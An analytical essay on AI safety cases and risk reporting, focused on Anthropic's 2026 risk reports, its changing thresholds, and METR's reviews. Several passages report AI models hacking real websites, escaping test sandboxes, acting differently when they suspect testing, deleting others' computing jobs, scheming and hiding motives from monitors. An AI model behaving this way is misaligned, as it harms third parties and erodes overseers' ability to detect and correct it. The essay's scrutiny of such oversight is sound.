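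Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be short and easy to understand, with major involvement from front-line staff. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

### Who accepts what remains?

Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases could become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision already made. AI researchers have cited safety cases' record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to justify using them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers adopt the methods behind it.

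Their main complaint is that much of the research on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of release, when developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits an engine, but their safety case rests on decisions they made throughout the design as well. They keep revising it until the aircraft goes out of service.

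The criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's February report, which discusses the incentives in the model's training as well as the test results. The report also names changes that would require a new assessment. But Anthropic planned to publish it shortly after launching the model, so most outsiders could not use it to question the launch.

Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. One influential proposal limits AI safety cases to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. If training gave a model a slightly wrong goal, the fault might not count as a hazard under that definition until it could cause harm on that scale, even if it was already harming users in smaller ways.

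In established practice, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues describe a training method that reduced a model's scheming, or secret pursuit of its own aims, from more than 10% of cases to under 1%. Somebody then has to accept the remaining cases or keep working on them. They think regulators and users, as well as developers, should have a say in how much residual risk to tolerate. The main text of Anthropic's report describes the residual risk at length but does not name the person who accepted it.

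### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

Naming a risk owner achieves little if that person does not understand the risk they are accepting. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) think this lack of understanding is becoming more likely, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write a convincing safety case that nobody fully understands. They propose that decision-makers should have to show that they understand a safety case before relying on it.

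The decision-maker would write a statement covering the safety argument, the system, the decision and the reasons for considering that decision rather than another. For each part, they would have to say whether they could explain and defend it themselves or are trusting someone else's understanding, and justify any such trust. They would also list whatever they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. For example, a manager may not need to know how a model works internally if only its test results matter.

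An expert might then test the statement by planting errors in an analysis to see whether the decision-maker finds them, or by changing one fact and asking which claims become weaker. In another test, the decision-maker imagines that the choice has proved unsafe six months later and explains what they probably misjudged.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented firm, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. The firm wants to use a Google AI model to write the robots' software, and starts from a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause "severe harm" through scheming when used inside Google. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm. Earlier reviewers had assumed that it meant more than $1 billion of damage, but RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The case also relied on oversight inside Google that a customer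 would not have. The researchers therefore had to build a new case around RobotCorp's controls.

Their new case included a target probability of 1 in 10,000, which makes it more explicit than Anthropic's. But one of the researchers listed the source of that target and the consequences of delaying the decision as things not understood, and recorded that the decision depended on both. Under the proposed rules, the decision-maker must then come to understand them, justify trusting someone who does, or not decide. An engineer could explain how the target compares with those in other industries, but could not show by calculation that RobotCorp's workers ought to accept it.

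The work also led the researchers to change the decision they were assessing, from whether RobotCorp should start using the model to whether it should pay to develop better controls and gather more evidence. That is a good sign, since a case written only to confirm a conclusion would not have had this effect. The evidence is still thin, however, because a small team worked on one fictional company for 12 weeks and nobody has yet taken the tests.

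One test deals with risks accepted on trust. The decision-maker learns that the technical team did not properly understand a residual risk either, and has to describe how this would affect the decision. In a large company, a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues have not settled what would justify trust at each step. In their trial design, decision-makers mark their own answers to this test, so a chief executive who had trusted the wrong people could still pass.

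## What do system cards and risk reports disclose?

A system card covers more topics than a safety case but contains less argument. The card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 includes results on biological weapons, hacking, illegal drugs, surveillance, child safety, mental health and elections. In one of the unflattering results, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards the company applies in its products.

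In the card's summary, though, Anthropic gives an overall verdict on only a few of these harms. It calls the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", and judges that the model cannot yet replace the company's researchers or the scarce experts who could design a new kind of weapon. For the rest, it mostly compares the model with earlier Claude models. For example, it reports that Opus 5.5 handles requests about illegal drugs slightly worse than Opus 5 did, without stating how much worse the model would have had to be for Anthropic to delay the release.

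Anthropic's judgement about new weapons also relies on its earlier judgement of Claude Mythos 5.1. It reasons that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that kept that model below the threshold. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 as well. Modest differences between successive models can also add up to a large one.

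Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes an exercise from its system card in which teams used the model on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger agreed that the model was below the threshold, but wanted to know what score would have put it above. The score is a finding, but someone has to choose whether a 5 or an 8 should count as dangerous, and should do so before seeing the score.

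### Three companies on the same points

OpenAI and Google DeepMind make many of the same choices in their safety frameworks, which they then apply in their system cards. The table compares their 2025 frameworks with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and its February 2026 risk report. It also includes one example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, an older model from August 2025. Frameworks describe what a company plans to do, so they cannot show how closely its later system cards followed them.

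| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms with a threshold | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Some harms without one | Hacking, though its cards report tests of it | Persuasion, which other company policies cover | Harms short of "severe", such as everyday fraud |
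| Example of a threshold | A model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce weapons experts | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known weapons | Abilities that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" |
| Baseline | "The best AI models as of 2023", for new weapons | Tools "available in 2021", for known weapons | "Historical rates" of progress, for AI research |
| Uncertainty | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", for new weapons | A "precautionary approach" to GPT-5's abilities in biology | An "alert threshold" that a model should reach before the critical level |
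| Benefits | "A societal cost-benefit test" | No formal comparison with the risks | No formal comparison with the risks |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, whose decisions the board can reverse | A governance body inside the company |

OpenAI and Anthropic each use a fixed year as a baseline, but OpenAI's is before ChatGPT's release and Anthropic's is after it. Help that a chatbot could give in 2023 therefore counts as new danger under OpenAI's baseline and as background under Anthropic's. The two companies could test the same model, get the same results and reach different verdicts.

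OpenAI disclosed its default for GPT-5, which was to apply the stricter safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This is a policy choice in the sense used by the American committee of 1983, and OpenAI labelled it as one by calling it precautionary.

Hacking is missing from Anthropic's column. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund noticed that the company removed its references to cyber operations when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, without explaining why. They guessed that Anthropic now thought such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In an appendix to its February report, Anthropic lists its general criteria for choosing threats: high damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI, and scenarios that seem plausible given history. It says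 it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and at other times reasons informally. The appendix does not include those estimates, so a reader cannot check how close hacking came to being included.

### What the policy requires

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must rate the remaining risk from each threat and overall, and explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems.

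Further duties apply if Anthropic decides that systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. It must then cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits would come from keeping its present models or building more capable ones;
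- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, must approve the report in addition to the usual approvers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

These duties are useful because they make it harder for a company to conclude that a danger is small just because its own share of it is small. But Anthropic does not define what counts as a "high" risk or what separates a major role from a minor one, and the executives whose power the rule limits are also the first to judge whether it applies.

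Anthropic also defines absolute risk in two ways. In its policy, the absolute risk from a threat is "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". In its February report, absolute risk is the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

The two definitions can give very different figures. Suppose there are ten developers, and that Anthropic and four others each leave a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe, while the other five each leave 0.05%. Anthropic's absolute risk is 0.01% under the policy's definition and about 0.1% under the February one. The total risk people face is about 0.3%. Neither definition gives this figure, because the policy's leaves out the other developers and the February one assumes they are all as careful as Anthropic. The February definition is a good test of whether Anthropic's practices would be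 safe enough if every developer adopted them, but a poor guide to how worried a government should be.

#### Moving thresholds

The wording of the thresholds has changed too. In February, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic revised it to require that a model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but lowered the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19. The specialist requirement makes the threshold harder to reach, while the lower damage level makes it easier. Judging which change matters more would require knowing how many models and weapons fall between the old wording and the new.

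For automated research, one way to reach the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of AI itself. Anthropic clarified in July that the overall pace has to rise. Suppose human researchers were running out of ideas and progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it at its old speed. The threshold would not apply, even though progress would be twice as fast as people could manage alone. This fits Anthropic's stated aim of catching runaway acceleration, but an industry could come to depend on AI for half its progress without reaching the threshold.

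In November, Thezvi objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold, citing an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, and faster research does not necessarily mean equally fast progress. Even so, the best guess and the upper figure fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 2. Anthropic needs a rule for such cases, and any rule would involve judging whether it is worse to conclude wrongly that a model has reached the threshold or that it has not.

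### The "societal cost-benefit test"

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do "potentially beneficial" things.

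The benefits it lists come from being one of the leading AI companies, which lets it put extra effort into valuable uses of AI, develop safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and tell governments and the public what the technology can do. Its examples include discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profit organisations, and software connections to scientific literature that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It also mentions its published safety research and its support for California's SB 53.

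Anthropic counts only the benefits it adds beyond what the rest of the industry provides. This is stricter than counting everything Claude does for customers, many of whom could buy similar help elsewhere. But the people who benefit are not always the people at risk. A charity in California may get cheap software while a farmer in Kenya who has never used Claude shares the danger from a pandemic. A truly societal test would have to address how to weigh benefits to some people against risks to others, and the report's section on benefits does not.

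Anthropic gives no weights for comparing benefits with risks, so a reader cannot tell how many scientists would have to benefit to justify a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, or whether any number would. The figures for discounts and users measure activity, and Anthropic does not estimate how much better off anyone is as a result.

The only alternative it considers is losing its place among the leading companies, which would mean giving up a hard-won opportunity that would be hard to regain. It accepts that there are "many ways to have positive impact" besides the ones it lists, but compares none of them with its present course. It could have considered, for instance, staying six months behind its competitors or offering its strongest models only to vetted customers. The analysts who compared coal with nuclear power in the 1970s similarly left out the option of using less electricity.

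Anthropic acknowledges a large gap in its assessment of harms. Its success may speed up AI development elsewhere, because competitors copy its models' outputs, learn from its methods and attract investors by its example. The company says it is not obvious whether this raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic includes this caveat in the section that gives its verdict, but the executive summary repeats the verdict without it.

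Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic uses the same reasoning to limit a safeguard. It had not extended its strictest biological filters to every use that might help someone design a new weapon, because doing so could slow valuable medical research. It said it was unclear whether it could make the risk very low in a way that would pass a cost-benefit test for society. Readers learn more from this than from the overall verdict, because Anthropic names both sides of the trade-off and admits that the question is unsettled. By September it was releasing Opus 5.5 with what it called expanded biological safeguards.

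Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for saying little about benefits. It says the benefits section may have to play a larger role if the risks rise, and a rough comparison of risks and benefits is enough when the expected harm is clearly tiny. But this excuse depends on risk ratings of "low" and "very low", which have no numbers attached.

#### Putting numbers in

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic estimated in August that a given well-resourced group had a 1% to 10% chance of trying to make a new weapon much worse than COVID-19. It put the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon would be used at 5% to 20% per decade. For ten such groups, multiplying these figures gives a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range thezvi reports. Anthropic treated 1 in 50 as a high estimate, while thezvi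 thought it too low.

The August report also contains a rough price. Anthropic reckoned that a 1% yearly chance of another disaster like COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Take $200 billion for that figure, and assume that a new weapon would do ten times as much harm. If Anthropic's models raised the chance of such an attack by a tenth, the cost would be:

| Chance of an attack | Expected damage a year | Share due to Anthropic's models |
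|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 per decade (0.2% a year) | $400 billion | $40 billion |
| 1 in 20,000 per decade (0.0005% a year) | $1 billion | $100 million |

The one-tenth figure is invented, and the calculation covers only one of the threats Anthropic considers. Still, it shows what the verdict would depend on. The benefits Anthropic lists might well be worth more than $100 million a year, but showing that they were worth $40 billion would take a much stronger case.

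### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment label in a risk report published on 14 August 2026, because cybersecurity incidents had increased its uncertainty. The change may have been a finding about the models or a policy choice about how to label them.

Anthropic based its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that spans a wide range of situations. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought these claims probably still supported calling the risk "very low", but chose "low" out of "an abundance of caution".

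The incidents were certainly findings. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The incidents are therefore evidence about both the models' behaviour and the company's ability to detect problems, and much of the case for low risk depends on that ability.

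How the incidents should affect the rating depends on what the rating measures. Suppose Anthropic's best guess before and after the incidents was a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, but that it now saw a 10% chance that it had misunderstood its models and the true figure was 1 in 1,000. The overall probability would be:

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 = about 1 in 9,200

That is eleven times the best guess. If the rating describes the overall probability, greater uncertainty has raised the risk, and the new label reflects a finding. If it describes the best guess, that guess has not changed, and raising the label is a policy choice to lean towards caution. The phrase "an abundance of caution" suggests the second interpretation. Anthropic probably made a policy choice in response to real findings, but nobody outside the company can be sure without a probability for each label.

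The blogger offers a simpler reason for the change. Anthropic's eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if that risk belongs in the total, the total cannot be "very low".

If the policy was to raise the label whenever uncertainty grew, it is not clear that Anthropic followed it in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tests, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But its outputs more often expressed suspicion that it was in a test than those of other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this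 made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The label stayed at "low". Without a stated rule, readers cannot tell whether the better test results cancelled out the extra uncertainty or the company thought the August label already allowed for it.

Another revision in August looks much more like a factual finding. Anthropic revised its February rating for biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February rating had counted filters that block dangerous requests among the main protections, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some chats had gone unfiltered for eleven months, until April 2026. These chats came from roughly 50,000 people whom outside contractors had engaged to give feedback on the models. The February rating had therefore assumed more protection than existed, and recognising this required no change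 in anyone's values.

Anthropic also disclosed mistakes in training. A model's written reasoning is useful to safety researchers only if the model has no incentive to make it look good, so developers try to hide it from the software that assigns rewards. That software nevertheless had access to the reasoning in 5.1% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the company believed this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In another case, an employee's unmonitored AI agent started further agents on a sensitive computer cluster, where they deleted other people's computing jobs. A company that only wanted to look safe would have left these incidents out, but readers still don't know how much each mistake counted towards the rating.

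The change of label from "very low" to "low" had few visible consequences. Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release its more capable "Model 2", but was not slowing its development broadly. Anthropic's policy imposes extra duties only when the risk across the industry is "high", so the change triggered none. The company again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test, citing new benefits that included its delay in releasing Mythos Preview more widely and its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons. In thezvi's summary of that section, these benefits appear as a list, with no weights and no alternative courses of action.

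### Candour or discretion?

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3 of the policy contains no such commitment, although the company says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

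Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it believes the danger depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on an escape clause in the old policy, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold,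 since admitting it could oblige the company to add very costly safeguards or stop.

Their worries are also serious. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger because it would have been costly, while a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead would attract much less attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the weaker promises without the risk reports. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe that the old commitment was firmer than it was.

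On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced that threshold with a higher one. A critic can say that Anthropic moved the limit just as its models were approaching it, while a defender can reply that the supposedly fixed limit already depended on discretion.

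By July the company had revised version 3 four times, and three of those revisions reworded a threshold. Some changes were clarifications readers had asked for. But thezvi argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular case shouldn't count, since that is the purpose of committing in advance.

The defence of version 3 is convincing about the promise to pause, because a promise that a company would not keep is worse than none. It does not explain the missing numbers. Competition may prevent Anthropic from stopping alone, but the company could still publish the probability at which it would call a risk "high". Readers could then see when Anthropic was using its freedom to act, and the company would not have to give up that freedom.

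OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives it discretion to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer, stating only that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

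OpenAI therefore starts from strong safeguards and can lower them. Anthropic's old policy worked much the same way, but version 3 starts from a lower level and adds safeguards in certain circumstances. Anthropic promises to delay its own work until it meets the corresponding standard if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. Both conditions are demanding, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they hold.

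OpenAI and Anthropic also measure their safeguards against different competitors. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 50%. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 51%, so its minimum depends on the least careful company. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, which means comparing itself with the most careful company instead. But it does not promise to delay a release until it has caught up.

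## What happens when developers assess themselves?

A developer can reach a favourable verdict on its own model without writing anything false. Suppose a neutral assessor would expect the invented company's model to cause 60 deaths a year, above the board's limit of 25. If the company's own team makes five choices that each lower the estimate by a fifth, its estimate is 60 × 0.8⁵, or about 20, and the company can release the model. This can happen even if each choice is defensible and nobody on the team intended the combined effect.

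A developer assessing its own model can choose the scope, baseline and wording that make the model look safer. A company that would rather not know how much fraud its model assists has little reason to test for this, and without a test it can truthfully say that it has no data. Its assessment team could subtract the risk that competitors' models already pose only when doing so makes its own model look better. The team could also write that it "found no evidence" of an ability it had hardly looked for.

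Less obviously, developers can bias a result by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose that 2% of attempts really get past the safeguards, and the company hopes to report no more than 1%. A test of 100 attempts will give that result about 40% of the time by luck. After a bad result, the staff look for a flaw in the test, probably find one, and run it again. If they run up to three tests, the chance that at least one gives the result they hoped for is about 79%. They may sincerely believe that the last test was the best one, but they would not have looked so hard for flaws in a good result.

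Redaction can also bias a report, even when the company has honest reasons for secrecy. According to a source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the information an outsider needs to judge the risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property. For example, both competitors and a regulator worried about runaway progress would want to know what is speeding up a company's research.

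### Why not leave it all to outsiders?

A developer's staff usually know far more about its model than anyone else. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher later complained that those agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

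Outside review can also take months, which is too slow for a company that releases a new model every month or two. METR began its first official review of an Anthropic risk report in August 2025 and finished in late October. Its review of one section of the February 2026 report came out in May.

The developer's staff can also act on what they find. An employee who discovers that a monitor misses a kind of attack may be able to fix it the same day, while an outside reviewer can only recommend a fix. Managers who have to sign an assessment themselves also cannot blame a consultant if it proves wrong. The Nimrod review raised a similar concern about safety cases written by outside consultants.

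These are good reasons for developers to do much of the work, but weaker reasons for them to decide what counts as enough evidence or an acceptable risk, because knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone special authority over those questions.

### Evidence from other fields

Medicine has the most data on what happens when the maker of a product pays for the research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who funded them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

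The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. The difference may therefore come from choices that standard quality checks miss, such as which treatment to compare against and how to word the conclusion. Part of it could have an innocent cause, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have reason to expect success. An AI developer usually has more freedom in choosing comparisons and wording conclusions than a drug company, which has to plan its main trials in advance and submit the data to a regulator.

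The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a strict public limit is not enough if the company supplies the assumptions behind the assessment. The FAA sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

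Boeing assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. The committee also found that Boeing staff had proposed in 2013 to present MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing function, because calling it new might require more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees with delegated authority who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

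The committee was looking back after two disasters, and flying had become much safer over decades of delegation. But the four-second assumption mattered in the same way as the hypothetical team's assumption about criminals, which could determine whether the team's model met a regulator's limit.

#### Does disclosing the conflict help?

The easiest remedy is to tell readers about the conflict of interest, but this can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins. They could see the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they received advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

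Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $20.16 if the guessers did not know about the conflict of interest, and $24.16 if they did. Disclosure may have made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, or they may have expected the guessers to discount their advice. The guessers did discount it, but not by enough, so their guesses were less accurate with disclosure and the advisers earned more.

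Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2013 Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest did so more often when they would otherwise have to disclose it. In 2019 Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

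These experiments involved individuals and small sums, so their results may not apply to companies. An outside reviewer can avoid conflicts of interest by refusing shares and fees, but a developer cannot avoid its main conflict, because it owns the model. A duty to disclose interests is therefore more likely to improve the behaviour of reviewers than of developers, so developers should publish their assumptions as well.

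### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published reviews of five Anthropic assessments between October 2025 and November 2026, and each time it agreed with the company's main conclusion about risk. METR's reasons make that record less reassuring. It disagreed with Anthropic on some facts, such as whether a model could hide its motives, and on how much evidence a claim like "very low risk" requires.

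#### October 2025

The main factual dispute in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks. METR answered that keeping quiet about a bad motive might not be a complex task, because training could teach a model never to mention the motive in its written reasoning.

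This depended partly on whether training had put pressure on that reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

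METR complained that Anthropic had not specified how complex a task must be for its claim to apply, or which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they proved wrong. It also thought Anthropic overstated what it had learned from trials in which auditors found faults that researchers had planted in a model. Those faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was little evidence that the auditors would notice a subtle one.

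METR's list of significant issues fell from six to three after several rounds of revision. METR called an issue significant if it added real uncertainty to a claim but did not change the overall conclusion. The revisions improved the report, but METR published only its review of the improved version, so readers could not judge how well the company had done without help.

METR also used the label inconsistently, agreeing in one place that the risk was "very low" and in another that it was "low". Ten months later, Anthropic considered a change from one to the other important enough to announce. A reviewer cannot check a rating very precisely if neither side has defined it.

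#### March 2026

For its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The factual dispute was about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect. METR knew that the tests had missed some mild misbehaviour and suspected that they had missed more. It also thought the model might have behaved better in tests because it could tell it was being tested.

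The problem with the evidence was more serious. METR acknowledged that it was more confident in the rating because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March does not show that the company had enough evidence in February.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. This time METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to rely on its review of the original. This is better practice because a reviewer that assesses only the revised text is partly assessing its own suggestions.

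#### May 2026

METR concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was "very low". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

Anthropic's sabotage report cited a survey of 16 staff in which nobody gave the worrying answer. Anthropic made one plain factual error in summarising the survey, when it counted a missing answer as a "no". The error mattered far less than the survey's small size. Even if the 16 were a random sample, up to about 17% of all such staff could hold the worrying view, at the usual 95% confidence level. Leaving out the missing answer raises the figure only to 18%.

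METR objected mainly to the survey and to Anthropic's focus on full automation. It thought the survey had too few people and answer options and was poorly framed. METR's own earlier research had found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before that point.

METR still accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make to the section. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the conclusion lacked adequate support.

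#### A fourth incident

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in which its models had hacked real systems during tests, having already disclosed three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the case while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, in a set that Anthropic's own search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

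The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic's February report on that model nor METR's March review covered the case, because Anthropic did not yet know about it and METR's reviewers were working from Anthropic's evidence.

#### October 2026

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was more limited. METR says it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check.

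Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. On the standard of proof, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

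The shared label therefore hides a disagreement that matters for later models. A more capable successor may also be safe if the current model is safe because of its good training and safeguards, but if the current model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, each improvement removes some of that protection. The visible change Anthropic made was to expand METR's access for future work, which it had done five days earlier.

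#### November 2026

METR then published two documents about automated research. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up.

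The dispute is partly factual, because METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. It is also about how much proof to require, because an early warning is of little use if the company waits for certainty before acting.

The second document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw internal test scores and computing figures, interviewed about 15 key staff, and sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In 2025, METR had judged that year's redactions small and reasonable. This time, it could share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence missing, but readers could not check much of its reasoning.

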